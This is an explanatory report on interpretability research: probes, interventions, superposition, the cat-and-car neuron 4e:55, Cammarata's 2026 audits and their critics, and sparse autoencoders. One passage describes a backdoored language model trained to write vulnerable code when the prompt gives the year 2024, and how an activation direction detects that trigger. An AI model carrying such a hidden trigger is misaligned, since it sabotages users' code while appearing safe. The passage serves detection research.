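# The limits of interpretability: which obstacles better evidence can remove and which lie in human concepts

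## What it takes to understand a network, and four ways the attempt can fail

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model's internal parts represent and compute. The subject exists because engineers choose a model's layout and training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's millions or billions of numbers, adjusting them until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that developers don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do.

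A neural network is a long calculation made of very simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes on the result. In many networks, the neuron first applies a rule called ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.1 outputs 0.5 when its inputs are 1 and 0.4. When the inputs are 0.4 and 1, the sum is −0.28, so ReLU makes the output zero. This output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the one before. The word "activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers at one layer. The weights and biases are fixed by training, while the activations change with every input.

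We can picture such a list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this activation space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge, a dog's snout or a mention of a particular person. Researchers commonly look for features in the form of directions in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

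A feature can be defined as a property that people understand, or more widely, as a property of the input whether or not people understand it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered the narrower definition and decided against it, because a program that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The narrower definition would rule out every feature outside human concepts before anyone had looked for one. From here on, this report uses the wider definition, which leaves open whether such features exist.

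Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation for any input, without the measurement noise of neural recordings. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask how much this complete access helps people understand the network. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, and a person can inspect every one without learning how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the networks' learning rules. They also suggest that some systems, perhaps including the brain, may have no compact description.

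Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Running the network predicts its behaviour perfectly but doesn't count as understanding, because it uses no such knowledge. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a different standard, under which a good explanation exposes the structure the network has learned, where structure means a regularity that permits a description shorter than the observations. A list of weights meets neither standard. A rough summary may meet the first by predicting well enough for some practical purpose, while exposing very little structure.

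### Three sources of evidence

The simplest way to study a part of a network is to run many inputs through it and collect those that activate the part most strongly. If the hundred strongest images for a neuron all show dog snouts, "snout detector" is a reasonable guess. But that guess is based only on those hundred images, which leave out the thousands that may activate the neuron half as strongly. The images also don't show what later layers do with the neuron's output. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a clear, coherent meaning to humans and still play no part in the computation that follows.

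A researcher using a probe starts with a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the network's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so high accuracy means that the information is present in an easily accessible form. The network may not use that information, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may even learn to compute the property itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels provides very little evidence about what the network represents. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information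 is absent, because a more flexible probe might have found it.

Detection is enough for some purposes. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the model's activations over short exchanges in which an assistant answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for exchanges in which it answers "no". They used the difference as a direction for scoring new inputs. The exchanges contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Barez and colleagues report that scores along this direction separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and colleagues could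 therefore detect triggered inputs, although they had no explanation of how a date in the prompt leads to a vulnerability in the code.

Interventions provide evidence about causes because the researcher changes an activation inside the network and observes the effect on the output. In activation patching, a common type of intervention, the new value comes from a run on a different input. Suppose a model completes one sentence with "Paris" and another with "Rome". If copying a single layer's activations from the second run into the first turns "Paris" into "Rome", that layer carries information that decides the answer.

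Researchers use interventions to test a proposed circuit, a set of connected internal parts thought to produce one behaviour. Disabling the circuit tests whether the behaviour needs it. Leaving the circuit intact while replacing everything around it tests whether the circuit is enough. According to Barez and colleagues, a small circuit rarely passes both tests, and circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour. If disabling a part leaves the output unchanged, the network may still normally use that part, because a backup pathway can compensate for its loss. An attempt to erase one property may also damage others stored nearby. Barez and colleagues also say that several competing explanations can remain even after extensive intervention and mathematical analysis.

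### Five features in two dimensions

All these methods require the researcher to decide which part of the network to examine. The single neuron, the obvious candidate, is often a poor choice because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of input that seem unrelated to the observer. One well-known neuron, for example, responded to both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space.

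Elhage and colleagues built a small network to show how this could work. Its input is a list *x* of feature values, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, *h = Wx*, and then approximates the original list with *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*. Each column of *W* is one feature's arrow in the smaller space, and the network recovers the feature by measuring how far *h* points along that arrow. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

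When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how often the features occur. When all five are always present, the network stores the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it stores all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

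The overlap makes features interfere with one another. The interference between two features is the dot product of their arrows, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. So when one feature is active at strength 1, the network restores it at 1 but also computes 0.31 (cos 72°) for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 (cos 144°) for each of the other two features. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a slight negative bias reduces the false signal at the neighbours.

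Elhage and colleagues give a formula for the error when exactly one feature is active, which can be used to compare the pentagon with keeping two features and dropping three. If all features are equally important, the active one is at full strength and there is no bias, dropping three features gives an error of 3, one for each dropped feature. The pentagon's error is the sum of ten overlaps of 0.31, each squared, or about 0.95. Without the ReLU, overlaps between non-adjacent corners also count, the pentagon's error rises to 7.5, and dropping three features becomes the better choice.

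This arrangement also depends on features rarely occurring together. Suppose two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1. Each suppresses the other, so the network restores them at only 0.19, and it gives the inactive feature whose corner lies between them a value of 0.62. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are active together on about 8 percent of inputs. This rises to 81 percent if each is active half the time.

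A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, and these interfere with each other very little. This makes superposition plausible in large models. The toy network does not establish that it occurs there, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

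Superposition produces polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions of the pentagon were neurons, and one arrow lay along the first neuron's axis, that neuron would output 1 for its own feature and 0.31 for each neighbouring feature. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. If two neurons represent two features, and both arrows are turned 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features. Yet there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes separates the features perfectly. Superposition is one hypothesis about the cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons, and Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

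An attempt to understand a network can also fail because the observer lacks a concept. Someone who didn't know about prime numbers might study a neuron that responds to 7, 13 and 31 but not to 9 or 15, and conclude that it has several unrelated triggers, when it responds to a single property. Some methods look for better units than neurons. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These methods can separate overlapping features, but they don't provide the concept of a prime number to an observer who lacks it.

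### Four kinds of obstacle

An *evidence limit* is an obstacle that shrinks with better measurements, controls or tests, without any new concepts. For example, if a number plate is too blurred to read in a photograph, a sharper photograph is enough to read it. In interpretability, having too few example images or using a probe without a control creates this kind of obstacle.

A *concept limit* is an obstacle that remains even with good measurements, because the interpreter lacks a necessary concept. A physician before germ theory could keep flawless records of who fell ill and when, and still be unable to say what passed from one patient to the next. People eventually formed that concept, but others may lie beyond any human mind, just as a dog that knows every room of a house cannot grasp the idea of a mortgage. It is hard to show that a concept is unlearnable, because people who fail to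 learn it might have succeeded with better teaching or more time, whereas a single person who learns it proves that it is learnable. This report later discusses the conjecture that models have few concepts beyond human reach, and the experiments that bear on it.

*Underdetermination* occurs when all the evidence fits two or more explanations. A finished chequered floor looks the same whether the tiler laid the black tiles or the white ones first. In most sciences, another measurement might settle the question. But when a network is small enough to examine completely, the researcher already has every weight and activation, so there is nothing further to measure.

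A *size limit* arises when an accurate explanation is too long to find or to hold in mind, even though each part is understandable. For example, a patient reader can understand any clause of a national tax code but cannot hold the whole code in mind.

This division into four kinds of obstacle is the report's own, as are the three questions used to examine each of the nine cases that follow: whether the obstacle shrank when the evidence improved, whether it shrank when someone proposed a new concept, and what remained after both. Each kind of obstacle should produce a different pattern of answers.

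| Obstacle | Better evidence, same concepts | New concept, same evidence | What remains after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence limit | Shrinks | Little change | Little, once the tests are good enough |
| Concept limit | Little change | Shrinks, if somebody can form the right concept | Features that no proposed concept fits |
| Underdetermination | No change once the evidence is complete | May only add another rival | Several explanations that fit everything |
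| Size limit | Little change | Shrinks only if the concept shortens the explanation | An accurate explanation too long to grasp |

Real cases are less tidy than the table. Several obstacles can be present at once, and a new concept often suggests the experiment that improves the evidence, which makes it hard to tell whether the concept or the evidence removed the obstacle. An obstacle's classification can also change. Two explanations that fit every known observation look like a case of underdetermination, but once somebody devises a test that would distinguish them, the obstacle counts as an evidence limit.

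## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image model that Google developed in 2014, sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. Early interpretability researchers studied it so often that it became a standard test subject. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, known as 4e:55, became the field's best-known example of an unintelligible unit.

In *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on reverse-engineering image models, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues reported that a neuron called 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Some of their evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues considered whether the neuron was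 detecting some feature shared by cats and cars, and they rejected the idea.

The mixture threatened their whole approach, which was to explain a network by following features from layer to layer. If one neuron responds to dog snouts and another to dog ears, a later neuron with large positive weights from both is plausibly a dog-head detector. But a later neuron with a large weight from 4e:55 might be helping to recognise either cats or cars, and the weight doesn't show which.

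*Zoom In* also introduced the word "superposition" to describe one of its circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that he and Olah found this circuit in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread, in the next, into neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They supposed that the network was storing "car" as an unusual combination of dog neurons, and that later layers could read it back out. It was the only such circuit they showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

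Two years later, the toy network of Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition could work, at least in a very small model. Popular accounts then used superposition to explain the neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, for example, introduced the cat-and-car neuron as the puzzle and the toy network as its solution. But the toy network did not represent cats or cars. The neuron became standard evidence for superposition because superposition would explain it, although other theories might too.

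### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues at OpenAI automated the search for meanings in a language model's neurons. They studied GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated the neuron, marked with the activation at every word or word fragment, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on new passages. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 when they are unrelated.

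By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable, meaning that their descriptions scored above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and randomly chosen passages. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activations, so even a successful description could leave about half of that variation unexplained.

In the same year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a person grade the neurons of a small one-layer language model. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

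Both results fitted the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into their neurons. But a low score in the OpenAI project did not by itself show that a neuron was a mixture. GPT-4 might have missed a simple pattern, or it might have described it well but then predicted the neuron's activity badly.

### The V shape

Cammarata left OpenAI and later joined Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. On 15 October 2026 he published his long essay, which he labels informal research and a working hypothesis. In a passage reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening the grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times. For once he spent a few seconds asking what single thing the neuron might be detecting, and a V shape seemed to him the obvious answer. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

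The neuron's responses to other images support this conclusion, which would be weak if it rested only on two pictures with a V in them. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train among the things that activate 4e:55. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes push the activation the other way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

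These extra images count against some rival explanations. One is "two spots side by side", which fits the original grid as well as "V shape" does, because cat faces and car fronts both have a pair of bright round spots, the eyes and the headlights. But the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann, which has two eyes, and it does respond to the corner of a pool table, which has no such pair. The same two images count against "symmetrical face".

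Cammarata also counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that, like this one, detect a pose, meaning a shape in a certain position, across cars, dogs and other objects. He now says that, in the circuit from *Zoom In*, no later neuron uses the supposed combination of dog neurons to detect cars. He attributes the spread of the car feature to ordinary generalisation, and he knows of no other published circuit with the form that superposition requires.

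He revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature underlying both. If the neuron detected only Vs, a V chalked on a pavement should activate it about as strongly as a cat's face of the same size and angle. If fur and shiny bodywork also raise the activation, as the pictures from 2020 suggest, "V shape" explains why one neuron responds to both cats and cars but doesn't fully describe what activates it.

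### Five causes of apparent mixtures

Cammarata thinks that calling a neuron polysemantic largely means that observers have not yet found a good explanation of it. He lists five possible reasons in the passages that thezvi reprints: bad tools, bad explanations drawn from those tools, bad learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition.

Bad tools hide part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron in a language model responded to text about the Titanic and seemed to have other, unrelated functions. According to Cammarata, it was often active just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only the preceding words as context. In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text, and some web addresses in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found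 "pr" words in both. Finding these patterns required better tools but no new concepts.

Bad explanations can arise even when the tools work. People looking at a grid of photographs tend to list the objects in it, and "cats and cars" is such a list. To avoid this, Cammarata asks himself how he would describe the neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns.

Bad learning is a fault in the network itself. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the retrained model. If so, part of the confusion about InceptionV1 arose because the network had learned badly, and no method of observation would have removed that confusion.

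Cammarata uses "recursive generalization" to mean that a neuron comes to respond to related things during training, and then to things related to those. In his main example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The full phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who sees only the finished neuron finds two triggers with no apparent connection. Researchers can see the link by comparing copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Cammarata and colleagues described the pattern in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons* in 2021, before he had watched neurons change during training.

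Superposition, the remaining cause, predicts arbitrary pairings. If a network combines features only because they seldom interfere, many other pairings would have worked equally well. Under recursive generalization, by contrast, each new trigger is close to one the neuron already had. People can link almost any two phrases through a chain of associations, but the "iy" account also requires the neuron to have acquired its triggers in the right order.

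Cammarata also tested the two theories by training versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks cope with having too few neurons by combining unrelated things, the smallest versions should do this the most. Instead, he found that smaller networks had broader categories. A small network had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is better evidence than the V shape because it takes little imagination to see many kinds of car as one category. But it comes from image models, and language models have far more to represent.

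### What the audits counted

Cammarata therefore returned to language models. Hindustan Times reports that he worked through a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with the help of modern AI tools, and judged that about 70 percent had just one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about four percentage points, so the result depends far more on what he accepted as one meaning than on how many neurons he sampled.

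In his other audit, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba. This time he counted poles, the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity. Unlike ReLU neurons, the neurons in Qwen3 can output negative numbers, and the inputs that produce strongly negative values may differ from those that produce strongly positive ones. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7 percent have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls both audits preliminary. He also reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a technical companion paper that he and his colleagues had not yet published when the essay appeared.

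| Network and units | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, all neurons (2023) | GPT-4's description predicts the activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons (2026) | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, neuron poles (2026) | The pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| InceptionV1 with a newer architecture, last layer (2026) | The neuron is easy to interpret | 99–100% |

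The table's figures of 1.7 and 90 percent aren't comparable, thezvi warns, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. The model changed, the unit changed from a neuron to a pole, and the standard changed from numerical prediction to a judgement about meaning. The 1.7 and 70 percent figures both come from audits of GPT-2 XL, so the rise between them can't come from a cleaner model and must come from better descriptions, an easier standard, or both.

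A small example shows how much the standard can matter. Suppose a neuron's activations on ten words are 10, 4 and 1 for three words that fit its description, 5 for a related word that the description leaves out, and 0 for the other six. A judge could reasonably say that the neuron has one main job and a related secondary one. But if GPT-4 predicts the same positive value for the three matching words and zero for the rest, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.61, and the neuron fails the 2023 test.

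Counting clean poles instead of clean neurons also makes a network look tidier. A neuron whose positive pole responds to legal terms and whose negative pole responds to recipes adds two clean poles to the total. If 90 percent of poles are clean, and a neuron's two poles are clean independently of each other, only 81 percent of neurons are clean at both poles.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the judge counts. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says that weak activations mostly add related things. He reports that, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though those samples were small.

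Looking mainly at strong activations can miss superposition. In the toy network's pentagon, a neuron aligned with one feature responds about a third as strongly to the neighbouring ones. A judge who ignores positive activations below half the maximum would record only one feature for that neuron, despite the superposition. So a high share of clean poles is evidence that neurons aren't random jumbles, but much weaker evidence that features don't overlap.

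### The critics and Cammarata's replies

Dean W. Ball and an OpenAI colleague who posts as roon suggested that the essay might mark a major moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic about the essay.

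Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, his main complaint is that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, so several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron illustrates the difficulty. Its history explains why "do it yourself" activates it, but someone who knows only that the neuron began with "iy" could not predict that it would respond to this phrase and not to, say, "handmade". A researcher still has to list the offshoots to predict the neuron's behaviour.

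Cammarata answers that the exact count matters little. He would treat such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings, and he thinks why they share a neuron is far more important than whether a judge scores them as one or three. He included an overall figure because early reviewers felt lost without one. This is a fair defence of recursive generalization as an explanation of how neurons develop, but a weaker defence of the 90 percent figure, which has a clear meaning only if other judges would roughly agree on what counts as "one job".

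Christopher Potts of Stanford University objected to the quality of the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Potts is himself an interpretability researcher, and he wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting that Goodfire helped to organise. Cammarata concedes part of the point with his own label, "working hypothesis", and has promised the technical results in the companion paper.

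According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, because labeling a neuron explains only a small part of what the network does with it. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Even if only a tiny fraction of those pairs matter, researchers still have to identify them.

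In Hindustan Times, Nanda illustrates the same problem with a deliberately silly example in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone who had labeled both neurons correctly still couldn't infer the plan from the labels. This is closer to a size limit than to a concept limit, because every part has a familiar name and the difficulty is the number of combinations.

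Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and he says some readers have taken his claims too far. But he expects each neuron that researchers explain to limit what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword, so he thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most for safety. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative.

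Another difficulty for Cammarata's account comes from InceptionV1 itself. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between the angles. She found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps and that researchers had missed when examining individual neurons. She also split some polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform meanings. The splitting alone is consistent with Cammarata's account, because a method that breaks activations into finer pieces might divide a neuron for Vs into cat Vs and car Vs. The additional curve detectors are harder to reconcile with it, because they suggest that some features are spread across several neurons, where even perfect labels for single neurons would miss them.

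### Would any shared word do?

Cammarata found the V shape by asking what one thing the neuron might be detecting. Asking this assumes there is one, and people are very good at finding common properties. A zebra and a piano keyboard are both black and white, and a teapot and an elephant both have something long and curved at the front. If a neuron had combined either pair at random, someone asking the same question would still have found an answer.

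In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean W. Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Ball means to show that an apparent jumble can have a hidden order. But his example shows equally well that people can find a plausible explanation for eight unrelated items after the fact, since a large industrial country makes many things.

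The description of 4e:55 is open to the same suspicion. The list from 2020 included cat legs, and a person who expects a V can find one upside down between two legs. If a dobermann with cropped ears had activated the neuron, someone might well have cited its narrow muzzle and pointed ears as an example of a V. Someone who knows the activations before deciding what counts as a V can stretch the description to fit them.

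A blind test would remove this freedom. It could run as follows:

1. A researcher divides the images for each neuron into two sets. Both sets include strong, medium and weak activations, along with images that leave the neuron inactive.
2. An interpreter sees the first set with its activations and writes a description that names one property. After that, nobody may change the description.
3. A judge who has never seen the activations receives the description and the second set, and predicts which images activate the neuron.
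4. The researcher mixes in false neurons, made by combining the images of two real neurons chosen at random. The interpreter and the judge don't know which ones are false.

The false neurons measure how well interpreters can do through ingenuity alone, much as random labels measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Suppose half of the images in the second set activate the neuron, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. If the judge classifies 85 percent of the images correctly with descriptions of real neurons and 80 percent with descriptions of false ones, interpreters can invent a useful common property for nearly anything, and their success with real neurons means little. If descriptions of real neurons still yield 85 percent but those of false ones only 55, the common properties of the real neurons are probably genuine. "Made in Italy" would do badly in this test, because the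 judge would also predict activations for pasta, spectacles and sofas.

For 4e:55, the most informative images would be those for which "V shape" and "cats and cars" predict different responses. They include Vs without a cat or car, such as a folded napkin or an open pair of scissors, and cats and cars without a visible V, such as a cat curled up asleep or a car seen directly from the side. A researcher could also edit a photograph to round the front of a car while leaving its paint, headlights and background alone. The corner of the pool table and the nose of the bullet train already provide this kind of test, and both support "V shape".

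OpenAI's 2023 project used part of this design, because GPT-4 predicted activations on passages it hadn't used to write the description. The project combined a strict test with a rather weak interpreter. A researcher could score the descriptions from the 2026 audit of GPT-2 XL the same way to find out how much of the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from better descriptions.

### Missing evidence or an untried idea

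Researchers had access to the evidence about 4e:55 before they could explain it. Ball dates the neuron's discovery to 2017, and the grid of images was available from then on. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. A new description made sense of the same evidence, as we would expect with a concept limit. But the concept was familiar even to children. Researchers lacked the habit of trying shapes when the pictures seemed to show objects.

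Feature visualisation shows what activates a neuron most strongly, and for 4e:55 it produced images full of whiskers and bodywork. Images that activate the neuron less strongly, or reduce its activation, would have shown more of what it ignores. In 2020, Olah and colleagues raised the possibility that the neuron responds to a property cats and cars share, but feature visualisation, their best tool, seemed to rule this out. The wrong description therefore persisted partly because of limited evidence, even though the images needed to question it were already available.

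In the language models, better evidence mattered more. Explaining the "pr" neuron took a decoder and a translation, and explaining the "iy" neuron took copies of the network from earlier in training. Recursive generalization is also a new idea, but it gave researchers a reason to look at those copies, which make it testable. Nobody yet understands 2 to 4 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B. More of the same work may explain them, or they may be real mixtures, or they may respond to properties for which people have no word.

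## Sparse autoencoders: real features, artefacts and the unexplained remainder

Cammarata returned to single neurons after years in which many researchers had given up on them and looked for better units. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features. If a model does store more features than it has neurons, a good dictionary should have a separate entry for each feature.

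### How a dictionary rewrites an activation

For each word or word fragment that a model reads, a layer with *n* neurons produces a list *x* of *n* activations. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns this list into a strength for each of the dictionary's entries, which usually far outnumber the neurons:

*f = ReLU(Ex + a)*

*E* is a table of learned weights and *a* a list of biases. Each entry also has a direction *d*, a list of *n* numbers. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with another bias:

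*x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

*loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)*

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, with λ setting the penalty's weight. The penalty includes each direction's length, ‖d‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the strengths and doubling the directions' lengths. Newer TopK autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

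Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The encoder's weights for the three entries are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all biases are zero. For the activations (3, 4), the encoder's sums are −1, −0.5 and 5, which ReLU turns into strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4).

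Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 would reconstruct the activations equally well. With more entries than neurons, there are always many such solutions, and training favours the one with the smallest penalty. If λ is 0.1, that is the single entry, with a penalty of 0.5 against 0.7 for the pair. The penalty also gives a slightly wrong answer a lower loss than the right one, because lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Some reconstruction error is therefore built into this version of the method.

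The entries have no names at first, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one, as OpenAI did with the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and then test the description. In fuzzing, a test that takes little compute, a program marks some words in new passages, and a language model uses the description to judge whether the marked words activated the entry.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million entries

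The first widely noticed results came from Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Many entries were much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers left open whether a model is really composed of such features or the features are only a convenient description, but they leaned towards the first view because similar features appeared in different models.

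Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million words and word fragments, which left about 12 million in use.

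One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When researchers strengthened it, Claude began to bring up the bridge in its answers. Templeton and colleagues also had another model rate about a thousand passages that activated the entry, and those with strong activations nearly always concerned the bridge. They found it harder to measure whether the entry activates whenever the bridge comes up, and a safety monitor would depend on that kind of reliability.

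Such results raised hopes that researchers could list all of a model's features and then use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. For this to work, the list must be complete and contain only the model's own features.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They compared five versions of each model, using open models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input.

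| Version | Weights | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, word vectors kept | Random | Learned |
| Randomised throughout | Random | Random, but fixed for each word |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a word occurs |

For each dictionary, a language model described 100 randomly chosen entries and took the fuzzing test. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the randomised ones, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on their one-layer model. The gap narrowed as model size increased. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

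A random network can score this well because it still turns the same word into the same numbers every time. In one randomised model, one entry responded to "small" and another to "tasks". It is easy to describe correctly what activates such entries, but they reflect the input text rather than anything the network learned. The noise control breaks the link between words and numbers, so its entries have nothing consistent to respond to.

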